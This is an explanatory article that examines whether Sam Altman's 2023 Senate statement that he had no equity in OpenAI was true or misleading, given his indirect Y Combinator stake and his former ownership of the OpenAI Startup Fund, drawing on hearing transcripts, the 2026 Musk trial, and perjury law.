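# Sam Altman's Senate statement that he had no equity in OpenAI, and his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund

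## What did Altman tell the Senate, and how did OpenAI pay him?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 he testified about artificial intelligence before a United States Senate subcommittee. When a senator asked about his income, he said he had no equity in OpenAI, meaning no ownership share in the company. His answer came into dispute in February 2024, when Axios reported that he was the legal owner of an investment fund called the OpenAI Startup Fund. It came up again in May 2026, when he confirmed in court that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

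People who argue about the statement often conflate three questions: whether it was literally true, whether it misled those who heard it, and whether Altman had other financial interests tied to OpenAI. The answers all depend on what he actually said, and several versions of his statement are in circulation.

### The exchange with Senator Kennedy

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the hearing, which took place before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. All three witnesses testified under oath. The official printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Blumenthal swore them in before Altman's opening statement, after explaining that this was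 the committee's custom.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable AI systems, a set of safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job, which got a laugh. When Kennedy asked whether other people could do it, Altman offered to send some names. Kennedy then asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?"

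"No," Altman said. "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy asked, "Really?" and Altman said, "Yes." Kennedy found that interesting and told him he needed a lawyer. Altman seems not to have caught the last word and asked what he needed. Kennedy said, "You need a lawyer or an agent." Altman replied, "I'm doing this because I love it." Kennedy then ended his questioning.

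Shortened quotations leave out much of this exchange. Kennedy's remark about a lawyer was a joke about Altman's pay, as the words "or an agent" make plain. Without those words, a reader who knows what came out later could easily take it for a warning about legal trouble. A later web article, Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*, also misplaces Altman's line about loving the job, giving it as his reply to Kennedy's surprise. Altman actually replied by confirming that he had no equity. Because he said so twice, the statement is harder to put down to a slip of the tongue.

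Another variant comes from Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a rush transcript from the day of the hearing. In it, Altman starts with "I make no…", breaks off, and then says that he gets paid enough for health insurance. It also runs "Really? Yeah. That's interesting" together as a single speech by Kennedy, which erases Altman's confirmation. Its speaker labels are unreliable in this part of the hearing. A few lines earlier, it attributes to Kennedy an offer to send recommendations that was obviously Altman's. It may record the false start more accurately than the official version, whose editors tidied up the speech (they print "because" where the rush transcript has "cuz"). The six words about equity are the same in both.

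Altman had a chance to add to his answer when senators sent him written questions after the hearing. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied on 22 June to Kennedy, Blumenthal, Thom Tillis and Richard Durbin. He wrote about licensing, copyright, children's safety and legal liability, but not about equity or pay, which nobody had asked about. Kennedy's questions were about what Congress should consider in drafting a law, which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for, and what a model has to pass before release. I therefore don't read the omission as concealment, and have to rely on the spoken exchange.

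### What owning part of OpenAI meant in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing, and OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm that it called a "capped-profit" company. Employees could receive "startup-like equity", but their returns, like those of investors, were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their financial returns.

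This arrangement was in place when Altman testified. It ended in October 2025, when OpenAI finished converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) called the change a recapitalisation.

People could hold equity in OpenAI in 2023, and it was unusual for a chief executive to have none. A listener at the hearing could have missed this. Marcus described OpenAI simply as a nonprofit. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey, who knew about the cap on investors, asked Altman "why nonprofit?" but interrupted him before he got to the for-profit arm.

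A person can own part of a company directly or indirectly. If a company has 1,000 shares and Anna holds 50 in her own name, she has a direct stake of 5%. If she holds none herself but owns a tenth of an investment fund that holds 100 shares, she has an indirect stake equivalent to ten shares, or 1% of the company. The company's list of owners shows the fund and not Anna, and she probably can't vote or sell those shares, but if the company doubles in value, so does her part of the fund's holding. In the second case, Anna could say "I have no equity in the company" and be right that no shares are in her name, but her listener would believe that she gains nothing when the share price rises.

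### Why he took no shares

One explanation offered for Altman's position rests on a rule about the board, of which he was a member. Under the 2019 arrangement only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time. The rule was real, but it did not by itself bar Altman. The board in March 2019 had eight members, and three of them worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Three is a minority of eight, so all three could have held stakes as long as the five outsiders held none. (One of the outsiders was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested. OpenAI's announcement leaves open whether that counted towards the limit.)

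A companion rule gave Altman a better reason to hold no equity. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI expressly included decisions about payouts. If Altman had owned shares, he would have had to step out of some of the most important decisions before the board.

Altman told Senator Kennedy that he loved the work, and in June 2023 he said he already had enough money. The claim about money is believable because he was rich before ChatGPT existed, but it better explains why he could afford to go without shares than why he would turn them down. He later said he regretted not taking any.

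### "Enough for health insurance"

Altman's statement about his pay is easy to check, because American nonprofits must file a yearly tax return listing what their directors and officers earn, including from affiliated companies. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists Altman for both 2023 and 2024, and Fortune (2024) gives his total pay for 2022.

| Year | Reportable pay | Other compensation (estimated) | Total |
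|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | not broken down by Fortune | not broken down by Fortune | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

The affiliated companies paid all of the reportable amounts, and the nonprofit paid Altman nothing. Nearly all of the increase in 2024 came from "other compensation", which includes benefits. The pay table gives only the total, so the reason for the increase is unclear.

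Altman's salary of about $65,000 was well above the price of health insurance, so "enough for health insurance" is not literally accurate. Fortune also quotes him as saying he gets "whatever the minimum for health insurance is", which sounds more like the lowest salary that would qualify him for the company's health plan. On either reading, he was right in substance, because the salary was very low for someone running a company of OpenAI's importance and low by OpenAI's own standards. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had $300,000 in reportable pay in 2023. In 2024 three outside directors each received $140,000 for an average of five hours a week, more than twice Altman's reportable pay for forty hours.

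However, low pay is poor evidence of having no financial motive at a company that can reward people in shares. Brockman's reportable pay in 2023 was $65,000, nearly identical to Altman's. The pay tables in the returns cover compensation but not shareholdings. OpenAI reported that its directors and officers had to disclose possible conflicts of interest every year, but the form didn't require it to report what they disclosed.

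Fortune put Altman's wealth at no less than $2 billion in November 2024. At his 2023 rate of pay, he would have needed more than 26,000 years to earn that. His wealth came from sources other than his salary, much of it from investments in other companies. Kennedy had asked whether he made a lot of money, without adding "from OpenAI". Altman answered "No" as if Kennedy had meant money from OpenAI, which was a natural way to take the question in that setting, so his answer described his pay there rather than his overall finances.

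### How the answer went over

The exchange lasted a few seconds in a hearing of nearly three hours, and early coverage led with other things. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, opened with Altman's call for government intervention. GeekWire (2023) noted that, unlike earlier technology bosses, he encouraged lawmakers to regulate his industry. A report carried by TechYes contrasted the senators' warmth with their treatment of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok, and highlighted Kennedy's question about working for a regulator, which came moments before the question about money.

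Altman made a very good impression at the hearing. Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn" and said he found his values compelling. Blumenthal agreed that he cared "deeply and intensely" about the dangers of AI. Marcus, a skeptic of the industry's claims, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was physically apparent to someone sitting next to him. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record only partly supports attributing this praise to Altman's answer about equity. None of the three mentioned his equity when they praised him, and both Booker and Blumenthal referred to private conversations with him, so at least some of their good opinion came from elsewhere. Rude Vulture later wrote that the equity answer helped to shape the public picture of a leader who put his mission before money.

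Still, the answer bore on something that worried the senators. Altman was asking Congress to license the most powerful AI systems, some of which his own company made. Marcus warned that such rules can end in "regulatory capture", where the burden keeps out small competitors and only big firms can cope. Altman had just said that regulation should not burden startups in that way. His proposal would have invited suspicion of self-interest if he had held a large stake in OpenAI, and his reply to Kennedy removed much of that suspicion. The reply did less to answer a worry Marcus raised near the end of the hearing, that Altman's values had become clear but other people could buy a company like OpenAI and do what they liked with it.

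## Did he have a stake in OpenAI when he said he had none?

Altman did have a financial interest in OpenAI when he answered Kennedy. He was an investor in a Y Combinator fund that had invested in OpenAI, which gave him an indirect stake. People have since argued about whether "I have no equity in OpenAI" was consistent with that stake.

### The Y Combinator fund

A limited partner in a venture fund puts in money and gets a share of the profits, but doesn't run the fund or pick its investments. Altman told a federal court in May 2026 that he was a limited partner in the Y Combinator fund, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch report.

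The Y Combinator fund probably didn't get its stake until OpenAI had a for-profit arm. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) notes that Y Combinator's offshoot YC Research provided seed money for OpenAI in 2016, while Altman was running Y Combinator. But OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit, and donors to a nonprofit don't receive shares.

The value of Altman's interest is harder to establish. One unnamed source who knows several OpenAI investors told Gruber that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth roughly $5.1 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Gruber gives no figure for Altman's share of that stake. Each 1% of it that belonged to him would be worth about $51 million, before the fund's managers took their cut.

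Those 2026 values are a poor guide to what he had in May 2023, when OpenAI was worth far less and capped what investors could receive. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a transcript from Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker compares equity in the capped company to a bond, because OpenAI's obligation ended once it had paid out what it owed. Since the recapitalisation, all shareholders have owned ordinary stock that rises in step with the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Altman's indirect stake can therefore grow more now than it could when he testified.

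### When it became public

Altman's indirect interest had been public for more than two years when he confirmed it under oath at the 2026 trial, but some coverage gave the impression that it had just come to light. Tech Brew, for example, wrote that Altman had told the Senate he had no equity stake "when, it now appears, he did", and that he had "admitted" the indirect stake the day before.

Gary Marcus had vouched for Altman's sincerity at the hearing. In December 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and taken him back, Marcus wrote that "I have no equity in OpenAI" was "only half the truth". In the passage, which Gruber quotes, Marcus said that Altman held no direct equity as far as he knew, but had an indirect stake through Y Combinator and should have disclosed it. Marcus thought the stake might be worth tens of millions of dollars.

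Marcus wrote that Altman owned a stake in Y Combinator, which owned a stake in OpenAI. Altman later testified in court that he was a limited partner in one of Y Combinator's funds. A part-owner of an investment firm can profit from every fund it manages, while a limited partner profits only from the funds he has put money into. If Altman's description is right, Marcus was correct that Altman had an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, but wrong about the form it took.

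OpenAI also acknowledged the interest on an earlier version of its web page about the company's structure, which described Altman's only interest as an indirect one through Y Combinator. If OpenAI posted this before the hearing, it's hard to argue that he was hiding the stake from anyone who looked. If OpenAI posted it afterwards, it was closer to a correction, and Kennedy could not have known about it when he asked his question. The current version lists the nonprofit foundation with 26%, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and investors with the remaining 47%, but doesn't mention Altman's interest.

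In December 2024, press reports described a second indirect interest, a small one through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. That is hard to reconcile with the word "only" in OpenAI's notice, unless Altman had already given up the interest when OpenAI wrote the notice. If he held it in May 2023, he also left it out of his answer to Kennedy, and the arguments about the Y Combinator stake apply equally to it.

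### The cross-examination

The Senate answer came up in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, brought against Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriching themselves. Altman testified in Oakland, California, on 12 May 2026, and Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, spent much of the cross-examination on Altman's honesty.

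Molo used the Senate answer to attack Altman's credibility, though it was not itself one of Musk's claims. According to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the jurors at the start of the trial that if they thought a witness had been untruthful about one thing, they could disregard all of that witness's testimony, or reject that part and accept the rest.

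Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so, then changed his answer to yes when Molo pressed him. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he hadn't. Molo then went through a long list of people who had accused Altman of deceiving them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo also challenged the 2023 testimony, saying Altman had told the senators he had no equity without disclosing his indirect interest.

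AIChief gives the fullest account of that exchange. Molo said to Altman that he hadn't told the Senate about his interest in OpenAI through a Y Combinator fund. "I didn't mention it in that testimony," Altman answered, but he thought people understood "what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was "a very sophisticated investor", but AIChief records no reply.

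AIChief's quotations from the trial may not be exact. It shortens Kennedy's joke from the Senate hearing to "You need a lawyer", leaving out the mention of an agent, and may have trimmed the courtroom dialogue too. Even reporters who covered the trial recorded some answers differently. Asked whether the jury should believe him, Altman said "I think that's up to them, but I believe so", according to The Ringer, while Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he simply said it should. The substance is better supported, because Bloomberg Government also reported that Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest, and The Mendocino Voice described the same challenge over his Senate testimony.

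If AIChief has the gist right, Altman's defence was that an interest of this kind was well understood to be different from what he had denied having. He didn't say that he had forgotten about the fund or hadn't known it held part of OpenAI, and he accepted Molo's premise that he already had the interest when he testified to the Senate.

Gonzalez Rogers grew impatient with Molo's list and told him he could stop because he had made his point, The Ringer reports. According to Daily Journal, she reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence" after Molo named more people and government bodies that he believed Altman had lied to. Outside the courthouse, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the questioning character assassination. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers then filed a brief complaining of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

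That complaint is somewhat fair as a response to a long recital of other people's accusations. It is much weaker as a response to the point about Y Combinator, because Altman confirmed on the witness stand that he had the interest and hadn't mentioned it. Molo's suggestion that Altman had deceived the Senate was an inference from those facts, and the judge's reminder applies to it.

The trial did not settle whether the inference was fair. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. National Law Review notes that the jury did not decide the merits of Musk's allegations. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned what OpenAI's founders owed to a charity and its donors, and an appeal over the time limit would have even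 less to do with what Altman told Kennedy.

### Was it true, and did it mislead?

The argument that Altman's statement was literally true is that people ordinarily use "equity" to mean shares that someone holds directly. A teacher whose pension fund owns Apple shares would not say that she has equity in Apple. The speaker in STVP's transcript used the word this way in 2024, when he was asked whether OpenAI's founders had equity and answered that Altman did not but the others did. He may not have known about the Y Combinator fund, though, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. In the technology industry, people who ask whether a chief executive has equity usually mean the shares or options he gets for doing the job. Altman had none, and he said he had no equity right after talking about his pay.

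Altman's position differs from the teacher's because her pension fund owns pieces of hundreds or thousands of companies, and she has no influence over any of them. Altman ran OpenAI, and he had also run the incubator whose fund invested in it. He could raise the value of his own indirect stake, which is why people ask executives about their financial interests. This bears on whether the interest was worth disclosing, but it doesn't make a limited partner a shareholder. In the ordinary meaning of "equity", Altman's statement was true.

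Whether the statement was misleading depends on what a listener would have taken from it, and Altman's case is weaker here. Kennedy had asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman brought up equity himself. The natural reason to mention it was to tell Kennedy that he would not get rich if OpenAI did well. Kennedy seems to have understood him that way, since he sounded surprised and joked about an agent. When Kennedy asked "Really?", Altman could easily have added "apart from a small interest through a fund", but he said "Yes" instead.

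Altman's courtroom answer doesn't help him much on this point. Venture investors may well understand that a passive owner of many funds has small interests in many companies. But however much Kennedy knew about investing, he could apply that to Altman only if he knew Altman was such an owner, and nothing in the exchange indicated that.

Journalists drew the broader conclusion too. Fortune (2023) described similar remarks by Altman at a technology conference in June as "disavowing any financial interest in OpenAI". Altman had an indirect one at the time. The same article quotes Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, who had told the New York Times that March that Altman was working on something that "won't make him richer". Graham was well placed to know that Y Combinator had invested in OpenAI. Perhaps he thought Altman's part was too small to count, which would give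 some support to Altman's view of it. But Graham was not a neutral judge of what needed mentioning, because, as Gruber points out, he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, are two of Y Combinator's four founding partners and so have a lot to gain from OpenAI's success.

Altman's answer was less misleading because his interest was relatively small. If Marcus's guess of tens of millions of dollars was about right, the stake was a small part of the fortune of at least $2 billion that Fortune later attributed to Altman. It was also tiny compared with what a founder and chief executive might have expected to own. At a valuation of $852 billion, 1% of OpenAI would be worth $8.5 billion. Altman told the jury that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million of his own money when it started, and later gave employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that", Bloomberg Government reported. If the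 senator had known all this, he might still have been impressed by how little Altman stood to gain, but Altman's answer left him thinking that the amount was zero.

Altman's answer was true in the ordinary sense of "equity" but misleading about whether he had anything to gain. It's harder to say whether he meant to mislead. He had invested in startups for years and had haggled with Musk in 2017 over how to divide the equity in a planned for-profit, so he knew the difference between owning shares and owning part of a fund. That fits equally well with choosing his words to hide the fund and with using "equity" the way investors do, without thinking about the fund during a few seconds of banter.

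### What the law requires

Two federal statutes could apply to a false answer at a Senate hearing. The perjury statute, section 1621 of Title 18 of the US Code, covers a witness who wilfully says something under oath that he does not believe to be true. The statement must be false and material, meaning that it could have influenced the body that heard it, whether or not it did. Section 1001 covers false statements to the government whether or not the speaker is under oath, including in investigations and reviews by congressional committees. It also prohibits hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Each offence normally carries a maximum of five years in prison.

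The Supreme Court considered true but misleading testimony in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). At a bankruptcy hearing for Samuel Bronston's film production company, a creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also once had a personal Swiss account, for nearly five years. The Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction. It held that the perjury statute does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness intends it to mislead, and that the questioner is responsible for noticing an evasive answer and pressing for a full one.

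*Bronston* would be a serious obstacle to prosecuting Altman. If "equity" meant shares he held himself, his answer was true and could not be perjury, whatever impression it gave. A prosecutor would have to argue that the word covered his interest in the fund and then prove that Altman understood it that way when he spoke. His trial testimony suggests he did not, although he had an obvious reason to give it. One difference between the cases favours a prosecutor in fairness, if not in law. Altman's answer sounded complete, so Kennedy had no cue to ask about funds, whereas an alert lawyer could have noticed that Bronston's reply answered a different question.

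Materiality would be easier to argue, because a witness's financial interest can affect how much weight senators give his advice. The defence could respond that Kennedy's question was half a joke and that a small interest in the fund would not have changed anyone's mind about licensing.

Section 1001's ban on concealment can apply to omissions, but courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose the omitted fact. A senator's offhand question about whether a witness makes a lot of money is a weak basis for a duty to list his fund investments.

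Around the time of the trial, the House Oversight Committee had opened an inquiry into Altman's finances, and Republican state attorneys general were calling for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to review his investments, according to Tech Brew. The Ringer cites a Wall Street Journal report that a congressional committee was looking into his conduct as well as his investments. Neither Tech Brew nor The Ringer mentions a criminal charge or a referral to prosecutors over the Senate answer. Prosecutors would have until May 2028 to bring a case under the usual five-year limit for federal crimes.

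## Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and could Altman profit from it?

Altman was the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund from its launch in 2021 until March 2024. The fund invested in other companies, not in OpenAI. Whether he could make money from it depends on private contracts about who got the profits. The Y Combinator fund, by contrast, owned part of OpenAI, and Altman was an investor with no say in running it.

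### How a venture fund pays the people who run it

A venture fund is usually a partnership that holds investors' money and the shares bought with it. Limited partners provide most of the money, and the general partner decides which startups to back and when to sell. The general partner is normally a company that exists only for this purpose, so whoever controls that company controls the fund. A separate management company employs the staff and pays the bills.

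The people who run a fund can earn money in two ways. The management company charges investors a yearly fee, often about 2% of what they have committed. The general partner also gets carried interest, a share of the profits that is often about 20%, usually only after investors have got their original money back.

If a fund raised $175 million, invested it all in startups and later sold its holdings for $325 million, it would gain $150 million before fees. A 20% carried interest would pay the general partner $30 million of that gain, and the limited partners would share the other $120 million.

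Now suppose that three people are involved in this fund:

- Maria owns the general partner and makes every decision, but she has signed away her right to carried interest and has invested nothing. She gets nothing.
- Tom has no say in the fund but put in $1.75 million, or 1% of the total. He makes a profit of $1.2 million.
- Priya works for the management company, and her contract gives her a quarter of the carried interest. She gets $7.5 million without investing anything or controlling the fund.

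Contracts can separate control of a venture fund from having money in it or a share of the carried interest, and OpenAI maintains that Altman's position was like Maria's. Partners at venture firms commonly have all three, so it was natural to assume that Altman would profit from a fund he owned.

### How the Startup Fund was set up

The Startup Fund had the usual management company and a partnership that held the money. The management company dates from 16 July 2021, according to Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced. The partnership, OpenAI Startup Fund I, was formed on 28 July, a date that OpenAI (2025) accepted in its formal answer to Musk's lawsuit. By May 2023 the fund had $175 million in commitments and had invested in the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024).

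All of the fund's money came from outside investors, including Microsoft. Entrepreneur reported that the fund's website said "OpenAI itself is not an investor". Altman had once called it a "corporate venture fund", which normally means a fund that invests a company's own money. Axios considered outside limited partners unusual in a corporate fund but not unique. It was stranger that neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned the fund.

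Altman raised the fund's money from its limited partners and made investment decisions, according to Hu (2024), in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*. This control is valuable even without a share of the profits. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture investors often appoint directors to a startup's board and can influence who runs the company or whether it is sold, although the other directors can outvote those appointees.

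### How his ownership came out

Altman's role was disclosed in a public filing well before it became news. On 24 May 2023, eight days after his Senate testimony, the Startup Fund filed an amended Form D, a notice that funds raising money privately in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It listed Altman as "Manager of the General Partner" and reported that the fund had raised about $175 million from 14 investors. These details come from *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a Non-GAAP Investing newsletter article that also reports his ownership, based on the management company's SEC filing.

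Axios brought the arrangement to wide attention on 15 February 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had wanted to start quickly and that, because of its structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". The spokesperson added that OpenAI had always meant this to be temporary.

Axios pointed out that if Altman had not returned after OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, he might have been able to keep the fund. Axios asked whether any contract would have prevented that and got no answer. OpenAI said that it might need to re-examine its governance before changing the fund, and that it had to establish a new board first.

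OpenAI's explanation is plausible for 2021, because putting the fund in one person's name would have avoided working out how a nonprofit and its capped-profit company should own it. The explanation is less convincing as a reason for leaving the fund in Altman's name for more than two and a half years. OpenAI was able to create other companies during that time, and its court answer confirms that at least three were formed between December 2022 and March 2023.

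Ownership of the fund changed soon after OpenAI announced new directors in March 2024. An SEC filing of 29 March recorded that Altman no longer owned or controlled it. This order of events fits what OpenAI had told Axios, though the bad publicity may have sped up the transfer. Control passed to another individual, Ian Hathaway, rather than to OpenAI. Hathaway had been a partner at the fund since 2021. According to OpenAI, he had overseen its programme for young startups and led its investments in Harvey, the coding company Cursor and Ambience Healthcare.

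### The Vespers filings

On 3 April 2023, someone filed papers with California's Secretary of State that listed a company called Vespers Inc. as manager of the fund's general partner, with a Mr Vespers as chief executive. If the papers were genuine, Altman may not have controlled the fund when he spoke to the Senate.

Non-GAAP Investing found that Vespers Inc. had been incorporated that same day and later gave an address in an affordable housing complex in Santa Ana. A filing of 16 August 2023 no longer listed Vespers and restored OpenAI's San Francisco address. The newsletter theorizes that Vespers was a front for hidden transactions, but it offers no direct evidence of any and concedes that the theory may be its own "hallucination".

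Best of AI's *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024), a summary of a Business Insider report, gives OpenAI's simpler account. Spokesperson Madhav Dutt said that the documents were fabricated and that OpenAI learned of them in July 2023, when a journalist asked about them. The timing fits, since the correction came a month later. The fund's federal notice in May had also listed Altman, while the California record still listed Vespers. A false filing isn't far-fetched. Non-GAAP Investing itself cites a Wired investigation that found many states don't fully check whether the people signing company papers are real.

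The filings existed, but they don't show who submitted them or that Vespers Inc. ever handled the fund's money, so they are poor evidence that Altman gave up control before 2024.

### Did Altman have a right to the profits?

When control of the fund passed to Hathaway, OpenAI told Axios that the original arrangement "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", as Quartz reported. Taken at face value, this means that Altman had not put his own money into the fund and had no right to carried interest or a share of the management fees.

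Nothing in the public filings contradicts this, but OpenAI was vouching for its own chief executive. Several private documents could confirm it:

- **The fund's partnership agreement** would set out the fees and how the limited partners and the general partner divided any gain.
- **The general partner's operating agreement** would show who was entitled to its share. If Altman had given up his right to it, that should appear here or in a separate contract.
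- **The 2024 transfer agreement** would show whether he kept any claim on profits from earlier investments.
- **The partnerships' yearly tax forms** would show any income they had allocated to him.

Private funds rarely publish such papers, and these don't appear to be public. A Form D lists the amount raised and the people in charge, and the management company's SEC filing covers its ownership and the size of its funds, but neither shows who gets the carried interest. OpenAI also did not say in its statement who was entitled to it if Altman was not.

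OpenAI's answer to Musk's lawsuit adds little. Musk alleged that Altman "controls" the fund and stood to profit personally from its association with OpenAI. OpenAI responded "Denied" in April 2025, a year after Hathaway had taken over the fund, so it could deny the claim as worded without addressing the earlier period. The answer was also a lawyers' pleading, not sworn testimony.

Little can be concluded from OpenAI's denial about profits, because the company may have objected to only part of the allegation. It also denied in full a sentence alleging that Altman had made himself the fund's manager, that the fund had raised $175.25 million, and that Microsoft had a significant interest in it. But the fund's own SEC notice had reported about the same sum and listed Altman as manager of its general partner, so OpenAI may have objected to only part of that sentence.

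The fund's reported size doesn't settle the matter either. By April 2024 it had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to SEC filings cited in The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. That is $150 million more than the commitments reported in May 2023, but the difference doesn't establish that the fund had gained $150 million or that anyone was owed $30 million of it.

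However, gross assets are counted before subtracting debts, and they can include money raised since the earlier figure. If investors had added $100 million, the gain would be only $50 million and a 20% carried interest would be $10 million. The value of shares in private startups is also an estimate. A general partner normally collects carried interest only when the fund sells its holdings or otherwise pays out profits, and the holdings may be worth much less by then.

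### The fund after the handover

The fund's managers have also raised money through special purpose vehicles, which are separate partnerships that usually pool money for a single investment. OpenAI confirmed in its court answer when four of them were formed. The amounts come from Best of AI's *OpenAI Startup Fund raises additional $5M* (2024), a summary of a TechCrunch report from May 2024.

| Vehicle | Formed | Amount raised by May 2024 |
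|---|---|---|
| SPV I | 5 December 2023 | $15 million |
| SPV II | 4 April 2024 | $10 million |
| SPV III | 4 April 2024 | $5 million |
| SPV IV | 9 May 2024 | not reported |

SPV I filed its notice on 2 February 2024, according to the SEC's *Form D* (2024), while Altman still owned the main fund. Each vehicle has its own general partner, so each could have its own arrangement for carried interest. OpenAI's assurance about Altman referred to "the fund's initial GP structure" and did not mention SPV I separately. The other three vehicles came after the handover. SPV II amended its notice on 20 November 2024, according to the SEC's *Form D/A* (2024).

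Hathaway still seems to be in charge. In June 2026, FINTRX's *OPENAI STARTUP FUND MANAGEMENT, LLC*, a profile in a commercial database, listed him as the only contact and gave the management company the same street address as OpenAI. The profile doesn't name the owners, describing them only as "a domestic entity and an individual". The individual may well be Hathaway.

### What the board knew

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on the board that fired Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he "didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund", according to the transcript in Metacast's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. Meanwhile, she said, he constantly claimed to be an independent board member with no financial interest in the company. She gave this as one of several examples of Altman withholding information, misrepresenting events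 or lying.

According to a New York Times report quoted by Non-GAAP Investing, board members had grown concerned that Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure". This is compatible with Toner's claim, because the directors could have learned about his ownership from someone else.

One response to Toner is that the board already knew what kind of investor Altman was. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that he was widely known as an active venture investor, so people would expect him to have indirect interests connected with running OpenAI. This argument is stronger for his stakes in unrelated startups than for the Startup Fund. A director who knew that Altman invested widely would still assume that a fund with OpenAI's name belonged to OpenAI. Anyone could read the SEC filings, but directors shouldn't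 have to search them to learn what their chief executive owns.

In its answer to Musk, OpenAI denied that Altman had deliberately withheld information about his holdings to keep the board from discovering conflicts of interest. Hu also reported OpenAI's statement that an independent investigation after Altman's firing had found no wrongdoing over product safety or the company's finances. OpenAI did not say in either response whether Altman had told the board that he owned the fund.

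Former directors made their complaints under oath at the 2026 trial, but press coverage focused on examples other than the fund. In video testimony that jurors saw on 6 May, Toner said directors were routinely left uninformed and learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The next day the jury saw testimony from Tasha McCauley, another director who had left after Altman's return. She spoke of resistance to oversight and of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", but The Mendocino Voice reported nothing from her about the fund. This testimony supports Toner's general claim that Altman kept the board uninformed. Her specific claim about the fund still rests mainly on the podcast, where she was not under oath.

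When he testified, Altman attributed his firing to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His denial concerns his intent, so it could be true even if he never mentioned the fund.

### Does the fund contradict the Senate answer?

Owning the Startup Fund did not give Altman equity in OpenAI, because the fund owned shares in other companies, such as Descript and Harvey. If OpenAI's value had doubled, the fund's holdings would not have risen with it the way Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI would have.

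The plaintiffs in a June 2023 class-action lawsuit, which Non-GAAP Investing quotes, however, alleged that the fund had provided initial funding for OpenAI's for-profit arm and that people who took part in the fund had obtained ownership interests in OpenAI that way. The claim about initial funding can't be right, because OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, more than two years before the fund existed. The plaintiffs made both claims "upon information and belief", meaning that they believed them but were not asserting them from direct knowledge.

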